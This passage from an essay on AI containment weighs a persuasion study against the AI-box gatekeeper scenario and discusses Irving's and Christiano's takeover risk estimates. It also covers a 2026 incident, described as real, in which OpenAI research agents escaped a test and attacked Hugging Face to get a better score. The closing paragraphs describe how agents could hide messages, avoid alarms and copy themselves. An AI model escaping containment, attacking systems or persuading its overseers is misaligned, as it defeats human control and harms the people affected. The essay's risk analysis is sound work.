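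Unlike a gatekeeper, these participants had no reason to resist and little to lose. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question, or getting 21 pence from him, is far less than persuading him to open a box he has promised to keep shut. A gatekeeper also knows that he is talking to a machine and that it may be trying to escape. Knowing that it is a machine may not help him much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. But such a label doesn't warn readers that the AI is trying to escape, and their study didn't test anyone who had that warning.

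The results are more worrying for the people who decide whether a machine is safe, because an evaluator can make a mistake without breaking a promise, just by changing his opinion, which is what the experiments measured. Among participants who at first opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

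The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The fading doesn't help if a gatekeeper can open the box while he is still persuaded. A laboratory could therefore require a delay between deciding to release a machine and releasing it, though the study doesn't establish how long that delay would need to be. The laboratory could also limit the machine to short, slow messages. That would remove much of today's systems' advantage over people, but the machine would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and a superintelligence might need fewer words to persuade someone.

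### Irving's coin flip

Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, thinks machines are already acquiring the skills they would need to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of his essay in TIME magazine, lists four: hacking, persuasion, concealing thoughts from people, and coordination between agents. The July attack involved hacking and coordination, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion. Concealment would make the others more dangerous. OpenAI relied largely on its agents' written reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face. If future agents hide their reasoning, which Irving says is increasingly common in the most capable models, such an investigation will take longer or fail.

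Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome and wants to pause AI development now. He means the figure to reflect how many basic questions about AI are still open, and doesn't claim it is precise. He expects the answers to come too late for people to change course.

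Open questions alone don't make the odds even, though. Suppose there are two independent questions, each equally likely to turn out well or badly. The risk of disaster is 25 percent if both must turn out badly to cause it, and 75 percent if either is enough. So Irving also needs a view about how the questions combine. His case for a pause is stronger than his number, because a much lower chance of killing everyone would also be a good reason to stop.

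The events of 2026 did answer one question early enough to be useful, because AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company without instructions to do so. Irving could reply that this is not one of the questions he has in mind. In a June interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he expected a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached that point.

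### Careless guards or a stronger prisoner

Sceptics see the July attack mainly as a failure by OpenAI. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the company had not properly restricted its agents, and that the people who panicked were repeating the AI industry's own claims about how powerful its products are. Narayanan and Kapoor take a more moderate view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026). They report that cybersecurity specialists mostly blame a lack of basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment, and they see merit in both views. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They want companies to fund research into those methods, turn the results into usable tools, and change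 how they operate so that staff use the tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

If known methods would have contained the agents, their escape is weak evidence that boxes can't hold a capable machine. It is much better evidence that a rich and experienced laboratory may not build the best box it knows how to build. Premise 4 says that people could not *reliably* contain a superintelligence, and a box can be unreliable because its builders rushed as well as because the machine inside is clever. But rushing is easier to fix than a gap in intelligence, so the sceptics' explanation leaves more room for hope.

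Paul Christiano had long argued that people would learn a great deal from weaker systems, and he was alarmed by what this one revealed. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except mainly that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't treat people as obstacles. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thought they should probably slow down now. He said that an out-of-control group of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as the following year.

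The two things Christiano found missing are a large part of why people could repair the damage. The agents broke through barriers between them and a better score, and the people at OpenAI were not yet among those barriers. Agents that saw their operators as obstacles would have had a reason to hide their messages, avoid setting off Hugging Face's alarms and keep copies of themselves elsewhere. They would have had nine days to try this before OpenAI traced the attack. OpenAI was also lucky that the model it had to shut down was a research prototype, so no customer, hospital or power station had to manage without it.
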